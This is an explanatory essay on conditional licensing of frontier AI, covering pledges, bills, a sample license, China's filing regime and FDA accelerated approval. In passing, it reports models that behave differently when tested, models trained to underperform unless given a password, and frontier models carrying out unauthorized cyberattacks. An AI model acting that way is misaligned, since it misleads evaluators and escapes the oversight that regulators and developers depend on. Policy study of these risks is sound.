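# Conditional Licensing of Frontier AI: Pledges, Sanctions and Public Records

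## What conditional licensing means and why it is proposed

Conditional licensing is a way of regulating the most powerful AI models. A government permits a developer to deploy a model in return for promises, such as to keep testing it or to report accidents, and the permission lasts only while the developer keeps them. Banks, airlines, power stations and drug makers already operate under official permissions that carry continuing duties. Congress has passed no law of this kind for AI models, though several pending bills propose something close to it. In 2026 the US government restricted models from Anthropic, a leading developer, and then lifted the restrictions in return for pledges.

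### The basic terms

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training. The developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through it, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program performs well. Because the weights store what the model learned, anyone who has a copy of them has the model.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and detailed case for licensing, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) added to the definition that the model could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They wrote "could" because the rules have to apply before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities. They conceded that this definition was too loose for a statute and suggested starting with the amount of computation used in training, with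 10^26 operations as a plausible threshold. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses the same figure. Training computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that developers can now improve a model by using more computation while it answers questions, which a training threshold does not count.

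To *deploy* a model, under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, is to release it, sell it or otherwise give access to it outside the developer's own custody. That leaves out a model that a company uses only in-house, and the omission matters, since leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public. A *license* is official permission to deploy. (In software the word also means the terms on which a company lets customers use its product. Here it always means permission from a public authority.)

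A *pledge* is a developer's stated promise about its future conduct or its model. Official documents usually call it a "commitment". Many pledges appear in a *safety framework*, a document that says which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI's framework, for example, had a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for models that could open new ones. If a model reached "Critical", the company was to halt further development until specified safeguards were in place.

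### Four ways to govern a release

In 2025, several companies' tests could not rule out that their new models would help a novice build a biological weapon. The companies released the models with extra safeguards. The legal consequences of such a finding depend on the kind of regulatory regime in force.

Under a disclosure-only rule, the developer publishes the finding and may still release the model. Some state and EU rules already require disclosures about risk. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic in 2026, that relies mostly on this approach. Large developers would test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by outside evaluators. The government could stop a release only by persuading a federal judge that the model could foreseeably and soon cause over $1 billion in losses or kill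 or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

Penalties after harm also leave the release decision with the developer, but make it pay if things go wrong. Two of the bills surveyed in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) would allow lawsuits against developers and operators over hacking by AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps. This approach is attractive because no official has to judge a model in advance. But harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it and the person who used it. With a biological weapon, a lawsuit would also come only after people had died, and the damages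 may exceed what the developer could pay.

Requiring approval before release reverses the default, so the developer must wait until the regulator is satisfied. Ordinary drug approval works this way. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that would move in this direction by giving the government power to block a model. An approval rule protects the public well if the evidence is available by the release date. Otherwise, the regulator has to refuse approval or guess whether the model is safe.

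Conditional approval lets a regulator approve a model while keeping some control. The nearest current proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model for dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities, and deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead.

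Real bills blur these categories. The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill forbids anyone to deploy a large model without taking part in a federal testing program, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Testing is mandatory, as it would be under a system of approval before release, but the model doesn't have to pass. A developer could therefore comply with the bill and still release a model that tested very badly.

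### What a regulator cannot know on release day

The argument for conditions is that the evidence about a model is incomplete when the developer wants to release it, and keeping the model in the laboratory longer does not complete that evidence.

Nobody can test a general-purpose model exhaustively, because people can put it to an almost unlimited range of tasks. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of users who discovered that asking a language model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Customers also retrain models on their own data and connect them to search engines and other software, so the system in use may be more capable than the one the regulator examined. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in the two, which makes a clean test result weaker evidence than it was in 2023.

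Some faults in AI models show up only in use. In one study, researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they endorsed conspiracy theories and gave unsafe medical advice. Yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models, so running the same tests for more weeks would not have exposed the problem.

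The regulator does not know everything the developer knows about what data went into the model, what safety problems arose in training, and how the model did on internal tests. Even with this information, the regulator may lack the people to interpret it. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, observed that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in companies and universities and is scarce in the federal government. The gap may be widening. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that favors mandatory audits, told the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

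A conditional license deals with this by dividing the evidence according to when it becomes available. Whatever tests can establish, the developer shows beforehand. Whatever only use can reveal becomes a duty to monitor, report and repair. The license also draws on the developer's private knowledge, at least in principle: a company that secretly doubts its safeguards has a reason to hesitate before pledging that they will hold, provided that a broken pledge costs it something. And because the same duties fall on every licensed developer, a careful company loses less ground to a careless one. (Foreign competitors outside the regime are another matter.)

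Conditional licensing assumes that the regulator can withdraw permission, which can be difficult. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, a language model. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. A regulator cannot revoke a license for copies on thousands of private computers, so conditions after release suit models that stay on the developer's own servers. For those models, all the developer's other pledges depend on its pledge to guard the weights. Withdrawing even one of these models would disrupt hospitals, banks and schools, which rely on a small number of them. The developer knows that a regulator will therefore be slow to do it.

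Anderljung and colleagues, who were early advocates of licensing, warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, that small companies could struggle with the cost, and that an under-informed regulator could be captured by the industry. They would have reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. That last judgment now looks dated, because frontier models have since carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, as AP recounts. The attacks make the risk less hypothetical, but they don't show that a license would have prevented them.

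### The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that a licensing regime would cover. Not all of the authors endorsed every claim. The paper contrasted fines, which a supervisory authority imposes after a violation, with a license, which the developer needs beforehand. Even in this early proposal the developer had a continuing duty, because a regulator would grant a deployment license, and sustain it, as long as the developer showed that it was meeting a set of safety standards.

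They also proposed licensing development itself. Models can be stolen before release, and companies use them internally or try them on small groups first, so much of the danger may come before deployment in the legal sense. They cited as precedents experimental aircraft, which need special certification for test flights in the United States, and laboratories holding dangerous pathogens, which must register with the government and accept inspections.

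Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing to Congress in a framework they announced on September 8, 2023 (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). The text from Blumenthal's office calls for an independent oversight body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models on condition that they maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and would keep a public database of models and significant failures.

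Others proposed licenses at several points in the supply chain. Smith outlined a system in which Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one license to train there and another to offer the resulting models to customers. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, describes the four senators' framework, which also covered hardware, development and deployment, but only for the very largest models.

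None of this became law, and federal proposals then grew more modest. Under the bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the Secretary of Energy would recommend a permanent system of oversight and consider licensing requirements for it, but the bill itself would not create a license. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days before their wider release, and it expressly disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. An accord he signed that September with the heads of the largest AI companies is also voluntary.

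### If-then commitments

While legislators discussed licenses, companies were developing something similar on their own, called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped work out the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. By the time he wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks along these lines, and sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to produce their own.

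In Karnofsky's worked example, the "if" is a tripwire capability where the model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model can do this, its developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to extract that advice, and may store its weights only where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do this should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

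Finding out whether a model has crossed the tripwire is the hard part. The ideal experiment would give determined novices the model, basic equipment and some money, and test whether they built the weapon more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute or, far more often, ask the model questions that are easier than the real job. A model that fails these questions probably can't do the real job, but evaluators learn much less from a pass. Developers can therefore leave a margin by applying the safeguards when a model seems close to the tripwire, as several did in 2025 when their tests could not rule out a dangerous capability.

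Part of the appeal of a conditional promise was political. People who expected dangerous capabilities within a year could sign the same promise as people who thought they would never arrive, because the skeptics thought it would require little of them beyond the testing. Such a promise also translates easily into a license condition, and Karnofsky noted that regulators could enforce these commitments. In the voluntary version, though, the company chooses the tripwire, runs the test and judges the result. OpenAI's framework, as it then stood, barred deployment of any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, whereas Google DeepMind's left the choice of safeguards to be settled case by case, which makes a breach difficult to detect.

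### From pledge to sanction

A conditional license has force only if five things happen in order. The developer makes a pledge, and the regulator grants approval based on it. Someone checks whether the developer is keeping the pledge. The result goes into a record, which determines the sanction. The sanction may be a fine, a suspension or a harder time getting the next model approved.

A failure in any part of this system weakens the other parts. For example, a developer may pledge to keep its model weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. If nobody has defined "highly unlikely", an inspector has no standard to check against. If no inspector comes, the record contains only the developer's own account of its security. Without a record, the regulator deciding on the company's next model can't tell whether a lapse is the first or the fifth. And if lapses carry no penalty, a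 developer can promise whatever will get it approved, so the regulator learns nothing from the promise and has little basis for the approval.

The voluntary frameworks contain plenty of pledges but lack most of the rest of the chain. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers comply, partly because there are no standardized external audits and little public information. A study they cite found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

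## How a conditional license is designed

The drafter of a conditional license must turn a vague pledge into a duty with a standard, a deadline, an inspector and a penalty. The drafter must also decide how long the license lasts and whether it remains valid if the model changes.

### The parts of a license

A regulator can license a company, a model or a single deployment. A company license, like a bank's charter, covers everything the company does. Withdrawing it shuts down all of the company's models at once, so the threat to withdraw it is hard to carry out. A model license covers one set of weights. A deployment license covers one model in one setting, such as on the developer's own servers for business customers. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed plan for certifying frontier models much as the United States certifies aircraft, combines the last two. Its certificate covers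 one model, lists the settings in which the developer may deploy it, and makes every other deployment illegal.

Smith described a variant in which the developer needs a license only to deploy a model, but to get it must show that it trained the model safely and securely. This spares the regulator a separate decision before training. However, someone may already have stolen the weights by the time anyone examines how well the developer protected them.

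Someone also has to decide whether to grant the license. Smith considered the Commerce Department, which runs export controls and has experience with model testing; the Energy Department, which has the national laboratories and already handles nuclear secrets; and a new agency. He thought the regulator's speed might matter most. Salvador would give each large project its own board of independent machine-learning experts and government inspectors. Finding people for these boards would be difficult. According to figures from around 2020, about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government, compared with 9% of doctorate holders generally.

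Some conditions apply both before and after approval. A safeguard that passes its test on release day can stop working a month later if users find a way around it, so the regulator needs to test it again. Smith also suggested requiring developers to monitor a deployed model's inputs and outputs for dangerous behavior.

The choice of permitted users matters a great deal for a model with strong cyber capabilities, because a model that can help a hospital's security team find a flaw in its network can also help a criminal find the same flaw. A license can therefore admit vetted defenders first and the general public later or not at all.

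A license can run for a fixed term or until the regulator withdraws it. A fixed term requires the developer to come back and show its record, and the license lapses if nobody acts, whereas an open-ended license continues, which favors the developer. Salvador's argument that regular renewal is unnecessary because newer models soon displace old ones seems hasty, since customers may keep an old model running in their products for years. The model can also grow more dangerous as people build better tools around it, which is Salvador's own reason for testing deployed models periodically.

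Updates are the most awkward part because developers often retrain a deployed model to fix a weakness, and waiting for approval would prolong the weakness. Under Salvador's plan, the developer notifies the regulator, keeps the model running and repeats a sample of the tests, with a larger sample for a bigger change. Many small updates could still add up to a model that nobody has examined as a whole, so a license should also require the full set of tests once the total change passes a threshold.

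### Full proof, staged release and declaration

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can find and exploit flaws in software.

If the regulator demands full proof, it first writes a list of requirements. The developer proposes a test for each one, runs the tests and submits the results. The regulator repeats some of the tests, checks the reasoning and grants the license only once the developer has met every requirement. Until then, no customer can use the model. This process protects the public well from the dangers the list covers, but not from those nobody thought to include. The regulator also learns nothing from real use before it decides.

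In a staged release, the regulator and developer agree on the order in which groups of users get access and the results that will open each stage. The developer might start with 50 vetted security companies for 30 days. If the safeguards hold and no serious incident occurs, it admits 5,000 business customers for 60 days, and then the public. In drug trials, too, the results of each phase shape the next. The regulator and developer need to set the criteria before the first stage because, once customers are waiting, the developer has a strong incentive to read an ambiguous result as a good one. For risks that are widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise calls for setting capability thresholds before deployment and keeping the ability to roll a model back or shut it down.

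However, small groups rarely reveal rare failures. If a model runs for 10,000 sessions without an incident, its true incident rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. (A standard rule of thumb puts the 95% confidence limit at three divided by the number of trials.) At 10 million sessions a day, that rate would produce 3,000 incidents a day. Vetted security professionals also behave much better than the people the regulator is worried about, so a first stage without incidents mostly shows that the model doesn't cause trouble by itself.

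Under the declaration design, the developer signs a statement that it has run the required tests and that the model meets the standard. Permission begins when the developer files the statement, and the regulator audits some developers afterwards. This design is cheap and fast. Salvador saw some value even in a gate where the regulator accepts the company's records as true, since a developer that wants quick approval might test more than it otherwise would.

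Regulators can rely on a developer's declaration only as far as they can check it. Volkswagen equipped 11 million diesel vehicles with software that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road, and this came out in 2015 when an employee defied his supervisors and told regulators. Researchers have trained AI models to perform like weaker ones unless the prompt contains a password, so a dishonest developer could similarly show an inspector a harmless-looking model and sell customers a dangerous one. If audits catch only one false declaration in five, the penalty must exceed five times the gain from lying to make a company that cares only about money tell the truth.

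Staged release is the strongest option for a model with uncertain cyber capabilities, provided the model stays on the developer's servers. The regulator doesn't need a complete list of dangers on release day, and a mistake in the first stage reaches few people. Declarations are better suited to minor updates of a model the regulator already knows.

### The "Certified Safe" schematic

Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate, worked out the full-proof design in more detail than most proposals contain. He based it on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for approving new types of aircraft, and imagined a Federal AI Administration to run it. The plan divides a model's life into five phases, and the developer needs the regulator's approval to move from one to the next.

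During ideation, the developer talks informally with the regulator and reports how much computation it plans to use. Projects below 10^26 operations then leave the process, unless the regulator keeps them in because of an unusual design.

Before training, the developer applies for a training authorization. The application describes the model, the data, the schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centers. The most original part of the plan is that the developer must also forecast how the model will score on tests at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. The developer has a reason to be accurate, because a forecast that is too high makes it pay for security it doesn't need, and one that is too low may lead the regulator to halt the training run. The accuracy of the forecast also shows the regulator whether the developer understands what it is building.

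During training, the developer tests saved copies of the unfinished model and compares their scores with its forecast. If the model matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training and is still improving fast, the board can stop the run. Meanwhile, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for deployment, called the certification basis, and a plan of tests to show that the model meets them. Salvador wanted the requirements to be as exact as aviation's, where emergency lights must keep working for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Regulators add requirements for unusual designs. The FAA added 32 for the Airbus A380, and an AI regulator might add one for a model that can browse the web unaided.

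Salvador called the next phase "compliance showing and finding". The developer runs the tests and arranges the results into an argument for each requirement. The regulator, with full access to the weights, repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer which ones. If the model falls short, the developer can offer more evidence or change the model, which requires redoing much of the testing. It can also ask to deploy the model in a narrower setting where the unmet requirement doesn't apply, so even a regime that requires full proof can end in a conditional license instead of a refusal.

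A developer that qualifies receives instructions for continued safety and a model deployment card, which states where and how it may deploy the model. After deployment, the developer and the regulator periodically test the model with the latest techniques, the developer reports incidents and near misses, and inspectors visit. The regulator can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

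Salvador sorted twelve difficulties with approval regulation into three groups. He called three shallow, including the fear that companies would train large models in secret, because so few data centers can do it. Four, including fraudulent test results, were "blurry", meaning that nobody yet knows how serious they are. The other five were deep, meaning that approval regulation would need a lot more work to succeed.

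One deep problem is that a list of safety requirements for AI might omit the danger that matters or miss how several small failures combine, because it would lack the decades of experience with real accidents that inform aviation's requirements. Another is that, even with a good list, developers may not have tests reliable enough to show that a model meets each requirement. A third is that a company could secretly deploy a model among its own staff, or substitute a different model for the one it had certified. Salvador's main answer to secret internal use was to protect and reward whistleblowers.

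The computation threshold also becomes outdated. Salvador cited a forecast that training a model with the capabilities implied by 10^26 operations, which cost over $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. A regulator that left the threshold unchanged would miss dangerous models that needed less computation, while its caseload filled up with small developers who could now afford to exceed the threshold.

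Salvador concluded that none of this was insurmountable, which is hard to reconcile with his own grades. The scheme depends on writing the requirements and showing that a model meets them. If the regulator can't do either, it will be certifying a level of safety that no one has demonstrated. The aviation model hasn't always worked either. Boeing covered up its knowledge of unsafe systems while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, and in 2021 it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a fraud charge. Salvador suggested that early requirements might have to be broad principles instead of exact tests. But a regulator that accepts weaker proof beforehand needs stronger conditions afterwards, so a realistic version of his plan would be close to conditional licensing.

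### China's security assessment and filing

Since August 15, 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have required some providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not internal research and use. The pre-launch requirement, in Article 17, applies to services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilization", meaning those that could influence what large numbers of people think or do.

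The provider files its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration and its generative service with the administration's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) lists the paperwork for a large model, which includes a business license, the identity papers of the person responsible for the algorithm and a signed compliance letter. The provider also submits its own assessment of its data and model security, its service agreement and its rules for annotating training data. It has to meet GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for the security of generative AI services (*Boiling the Frog*, 2026).

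A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model goes through a separate procedure called registration. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed filing by the end of 2025 and that local regulators had registered 435 applications. Notices collected in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) list another 48 services and 46 applications for January and February, and a further Digital Policy Alert entry lists 72 and 49 for March and April. If none has dropped out, the total is 868 services and 530 applications, far more than any proposed American license would cover.

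China's system falls somewhere between requiring full proof and accepting a declaration. Providers write their own security assessments, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says they must pass the assessment before deployment, so filing amounts to a form of permission.

Providers are subject to conditions in the form of continuing duties to deal with prohibited content, handle complaints and, since September 2025, label what their models generate. These duties come from general rules that bind every provider of a given kind of service. As far as the published rules show, regulators don't set individual terms for a particular model, such as a limit on its users or a capability at which the provider must stop expanding. The signed compliance letter is the closest thing to a pledge.

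The Chinese rules also address different dangers from the American licensing proposals. Much of the regime concerns the content a service provides to the public, which must be consistent with "core socialist values". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* treats the existing assessments as a foundation that the government could extend to more severe threats. It is unsettled whether the regime covers AI agents. *Boiling the Frog* treats agent services as overlapping with the generative services that must file, whereas *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the regime doesn't cover agents.

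### A sample license

The hypothetical license below covers one model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and applies only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. For the first 90 days, the developer may give access only to security teams it has vetted. After that, it may add business customers in stages. The license lasts 12 months, and renewal depends on the developer's record. The developer may make urgent safety repairs without prior approval but must report them to the regulator within 48 hours.

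| Condition | Measure | Evidence | Deadline | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a test report within 30 days | Results of every required test, including failures, for the version in use | The public report, with raw results sent to the regulator | 30 days after first deployment | Daily fine; no new users until publication |
| 2. Block at least 99% of requests in the regulator's misuse test | Share of 2,000 secret requests that yield no usable help with an attack | The regulator's own test of the live model | Before deployment, after each update, and quarterly without notice | Access limited to vetted teams and 14 days to repair; suspension if the retest fails |
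| 3. Protect the weights to a named security standard | Every control in the standard, at every site that holds the weights | An independent assessor's certificate, inspections and access logs | Before deployment, then yearly | Removal of the weights from the failing site; suspension until a compliant site is ready |
| 4. Report serious incidents within 72 hours | Time between the first credible internal report and notice to the regulator | The notice, compared with company logs and outside complaints | 72 hours, with a full account within 30 days | Fine that rises daily; revocation for deliberate concealment |
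| 5. Stop widening access if a stated capability threshold is passed | Whether the model, working alone, completes a specified simulated break-in in 3 of 10 attempts | Monthly tests by the developer, some repeated by the regulator | No new users from 24 hours after the result | Removal of users added since, and a fine for each; suspension for a second breach |

Anyone can see whether the developer published a report on time, but it is harder to judge whether the report is complete, so the regulator also needs the raw results. Without them, a developer could run a test ten times and publish only the best score.

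The 99% in the second condition means little without a sample size. Suppose the regulator sent only 100 requests and allowed one failure. A model that really blocks 97% of such requests would pass about one time in five, and a model that blocks 99.5% would fail about one time in eleven. With 2,000 requests and 20 permitted failures, both mistakes become very rare. The regulator also has to keep the requests secret, or the developer could train the model to refuse only those.

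Even a true rate of 99% offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore also needs to detect and ban persistent attackers, and this test doesn't measure whether it does. A model that refused everything would score 100%. The license relies on customers to deter developers from offering such a model, because security teams won't pay for one that won't help them.

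For model weights, the sanction applies when a required security control is missing, even if nothing has been stolen, because no sanction can bring stolen weights back. The security standard could grade sites by the attackers they can resist, from criminals with modest resources to foreign states, as *Certified Safe* suggests.

Under the incident condition, an incident is serious if someone dies or is seriously injured, the model breaks into a system it has no permission to enter, someone steals the weights, or many users find a way around the safeguards. The 72-hour reporting deadline runs from the first credible report inside the company, so the developer can't delay it by keeping its executives uninformed. The penalty is for late reporting, because developers would report fewer incidents if the regulator punished every one they reported.

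Under the last condition, a developer whose model crosses the threshold breaks its promise only if it keeps adding users. If an honest test result were enough to lose the license, developers would have reason to stop testing. Existing customers keep their access while the regulator considers what to do, which avoids a sudden shutdown but leaves them with a more dangerous model.

### Delay, incumbents and open weights

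Critics of licensing often raise delay first. Salvador himself observed in 2024 that no company's lead in frontier AI had lasted longer than a year. He took some comfort from drug approval, where the median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But an 11-month review would still use up almost all of a one-year lead. Delaying a cyber model also harms safety, because defenders have to wait for it while attackers may be using something else.

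Salvador's better reply is that the regulator can do much of its work while the model is still training. Staged release goes further by letting vetted defenders use the model while testing continues. A statutory deadline for the regulator would also cap the delay. But if a missed deadline means automatic approval, an understaffed agency will turn full proof into a declaration. The objection is strong against full proof but fairly weak against the sample license, which requires only a passed misuse test and a security certificate before the first deployment.

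Licensing may also protect the leading companies, which can afford lawyers and testers and already have a track record. Salvador noted that companies that often seek approval are likely to get quicker decisions and a lighter burden of proof. He still considered this a shallow problem, because few small companies can afford to train a frontier model and the government could subsidize those that do. His forecast about the threshold undermines the first reason, because many small companies will need a license if the cost of a covered model falls to $1 million.

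Fees on licensed companies could fund the subsidies. Similar fees already supply more than half of the US drug regulator's budget for medical product safety, but a regulator that depends on an industry's fees may become reluctant to offend it. Conditional licensing can help newcomers because a company with no record can start with a small group of users and earn a wider license, rather than having to produce years of evidence at the outset, as it would if full proof were required. A newcomer will still spend longer in the early stages than an established rival, so this reduces the advantage to incumbents but does not eliminate it.

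Open-weight models are the hardest case, because anyone can download, run and change them. Of the sample license's requirements, only the test report would still work. A developer can't protect weights that it has published. Downloaders can retrain the model until it stops refusing, so the 99% result would describe only the copy that the developer uploaded. The developer also can't see most incidents or stop the model from spreading when a test passes the threshold.

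A regulator could refuse to license open release above a certain capability. It could also demand much stronger proof of safety before release, and test the model with the same access an attacker would have. Salvador made the general point that testers should use whatever methods the planned deployment makes available, which for open weights includes retraining the model to remove its safeguards. Because retraining can remove a model's refusals, the developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous skill. Or the regulator could require the developer to run the model on its own servers for a period first, so that the regulator can learn from its use before making an irreversible decision.

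All three replies have drawbacks. Outside researchers can examine an open model far more closely than one they can reach only through a company's website, and small companies can build on it without asking permission. The case for refusal also weakens if an equally capable model is already available for download from another country. A national license does not bind foreign developers, and few governments are ready to regulate the models it misses. When the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements on the indicator that covers the governance of open-source AI.

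## Medicines approved on a promise of later evidence

Drug regulators have granted approvals on pledges for decades, and researchers have counted how many of those pledges companies kept. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has offered accelerated approval since 1992, and the European Union's equivalent, conditional marketing authorization, took its present form in 2006. Both allow a company to sell a medicine for a serious illness on preliminary evidence if it promises to complete the evidence later.

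### From application to final decision

In the United States, a company tests a drug on small groups of patients and then on larger ones, after planning what it will measure and how it will analyze the results. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog of the FDA's parent department, describes these steps as common to ordinary and accelerated approval. The main difference is that a company seeking accelerated approval can rely on a *surrogate endpoint*, a laboratory result or scan that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A shrinking tumor, for example, may mean that a patient will live longer, but some drugs shrink tumors without extending anyone's life. The FDA has to judge that the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.

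The company and the FDA then agree on a *confirmatory trial* to test whether the benefit is real, and on a completion date. The trial usually runs while the drug is on sale. If it succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval, or the company can take the drug off the market itself.

In Europe, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the medicine and the European Commission decides whether to approve it. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* (Nakamura, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria. The medicine must meet an unmet need, its benefits must outweigh its risks, and having it now must be worth the risk of incomplete data. The company must also be likely to supply the missing data. Under *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (European Commission, 2006), the company's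 promises become "specific obligations" to finish existing studies or carry out new ones.

The authorization publicly lists these obligations and their deadlines, and is valid for only a year. According to PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a summary from a network of pricing authorities, the company must apply for renewal at least six months before the authorization expires and include an interim report. Once the company has met every obligation, it receives a standard authorization. A company that breaches its obligations can be fined up to 5% of its EU turnover.

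The European authorization is therefore a fixed-term license, while the American approval is open-ended and continues until the FDA acts against it.

### How often companies kept their promises

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022) covers all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's main drug center granted from 1992 to 2021. The investigators used the FDA's database of promised trials as of May 2022 and interviewed FDA staff. They found 104 approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, including 35 with at least one trial past its original deadline. Four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans, had spent over $18 billion in four years on the 18 drugs covered by those 35 approvals.

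The late cases made up a third of the approvals with unfinished trials, but only an eighth of all approvals. Neither figure shows exactly how often companies broke their promises. BioPharma Dive noted that the FDA had granted 70 of the 278 approvals in 2020 and 2021, which means many of the unfinished trials were not yet due. But the count also leaves out trials that finished late and led to conversion.

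Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, looked at the same three decades and called the program largely successful. Half of the approvals had converted to regular ones, in a median time of 3.2 years. The researchers worked for the drug company Amgen, but their figures don't contradict the inspector general's, which measure something different. A conversion shows that the FDA accepted the company's evidence, not necessarily that the evidence showed patients were better off.

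*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval from the FDA from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 of the approvals to regular approval, ten had ended in withdrawal and seven were still undecided. In confirmatory trials, only 20 of the 46 had lengthened patients' lives or improved their quality of life. Nineteen had done neither, and seven had no results yet.

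So the FDA had converted some approvals to regular approval even though the drugs had not shown this kind of benefit. Liu and colleagues explained the gap by examining 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023. Only 19 were based on longer survival. Another 21 were based on progression-free survival, meaning the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies, and seven on tumor response. One drug won regular approval even though its confirmatory trial had failed.

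In many cases, a company that supplied only surrogate evidence was not evading its promise, because the promise required nothing more. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, an analysis of 38 drugs approved from 2012 to 2017, found that for 23 of them every required confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure. There are some good reasons to use surrogates. A trial that waits for patients to die takes much longer than one that waits for tumors to grow, and patients may value extra months without progression. But a second surrogate result leaves much of the original uncertainty.

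Early approval also had benefits. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what Medicare patients gained by getting drugs before the confirmatory evidence was in. They combined insurance records with trial results for 90 uses of cancer drugs approved from 2012 to 2020. About 179,000 patients had early access and gained around 76,000 years of life in total. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. Fewer than half of patients received a drug that extended survival, and 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

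These estimates depend on modeling, because the researchers had to project survival from published trial averages and infer from claims data which patients took a drug for which use. Still, it is believable that, broadly, early access did a lot of good in a few cases and little or none in most, and that the regulator couldn't reliably tell these cases apart at the time of approval.

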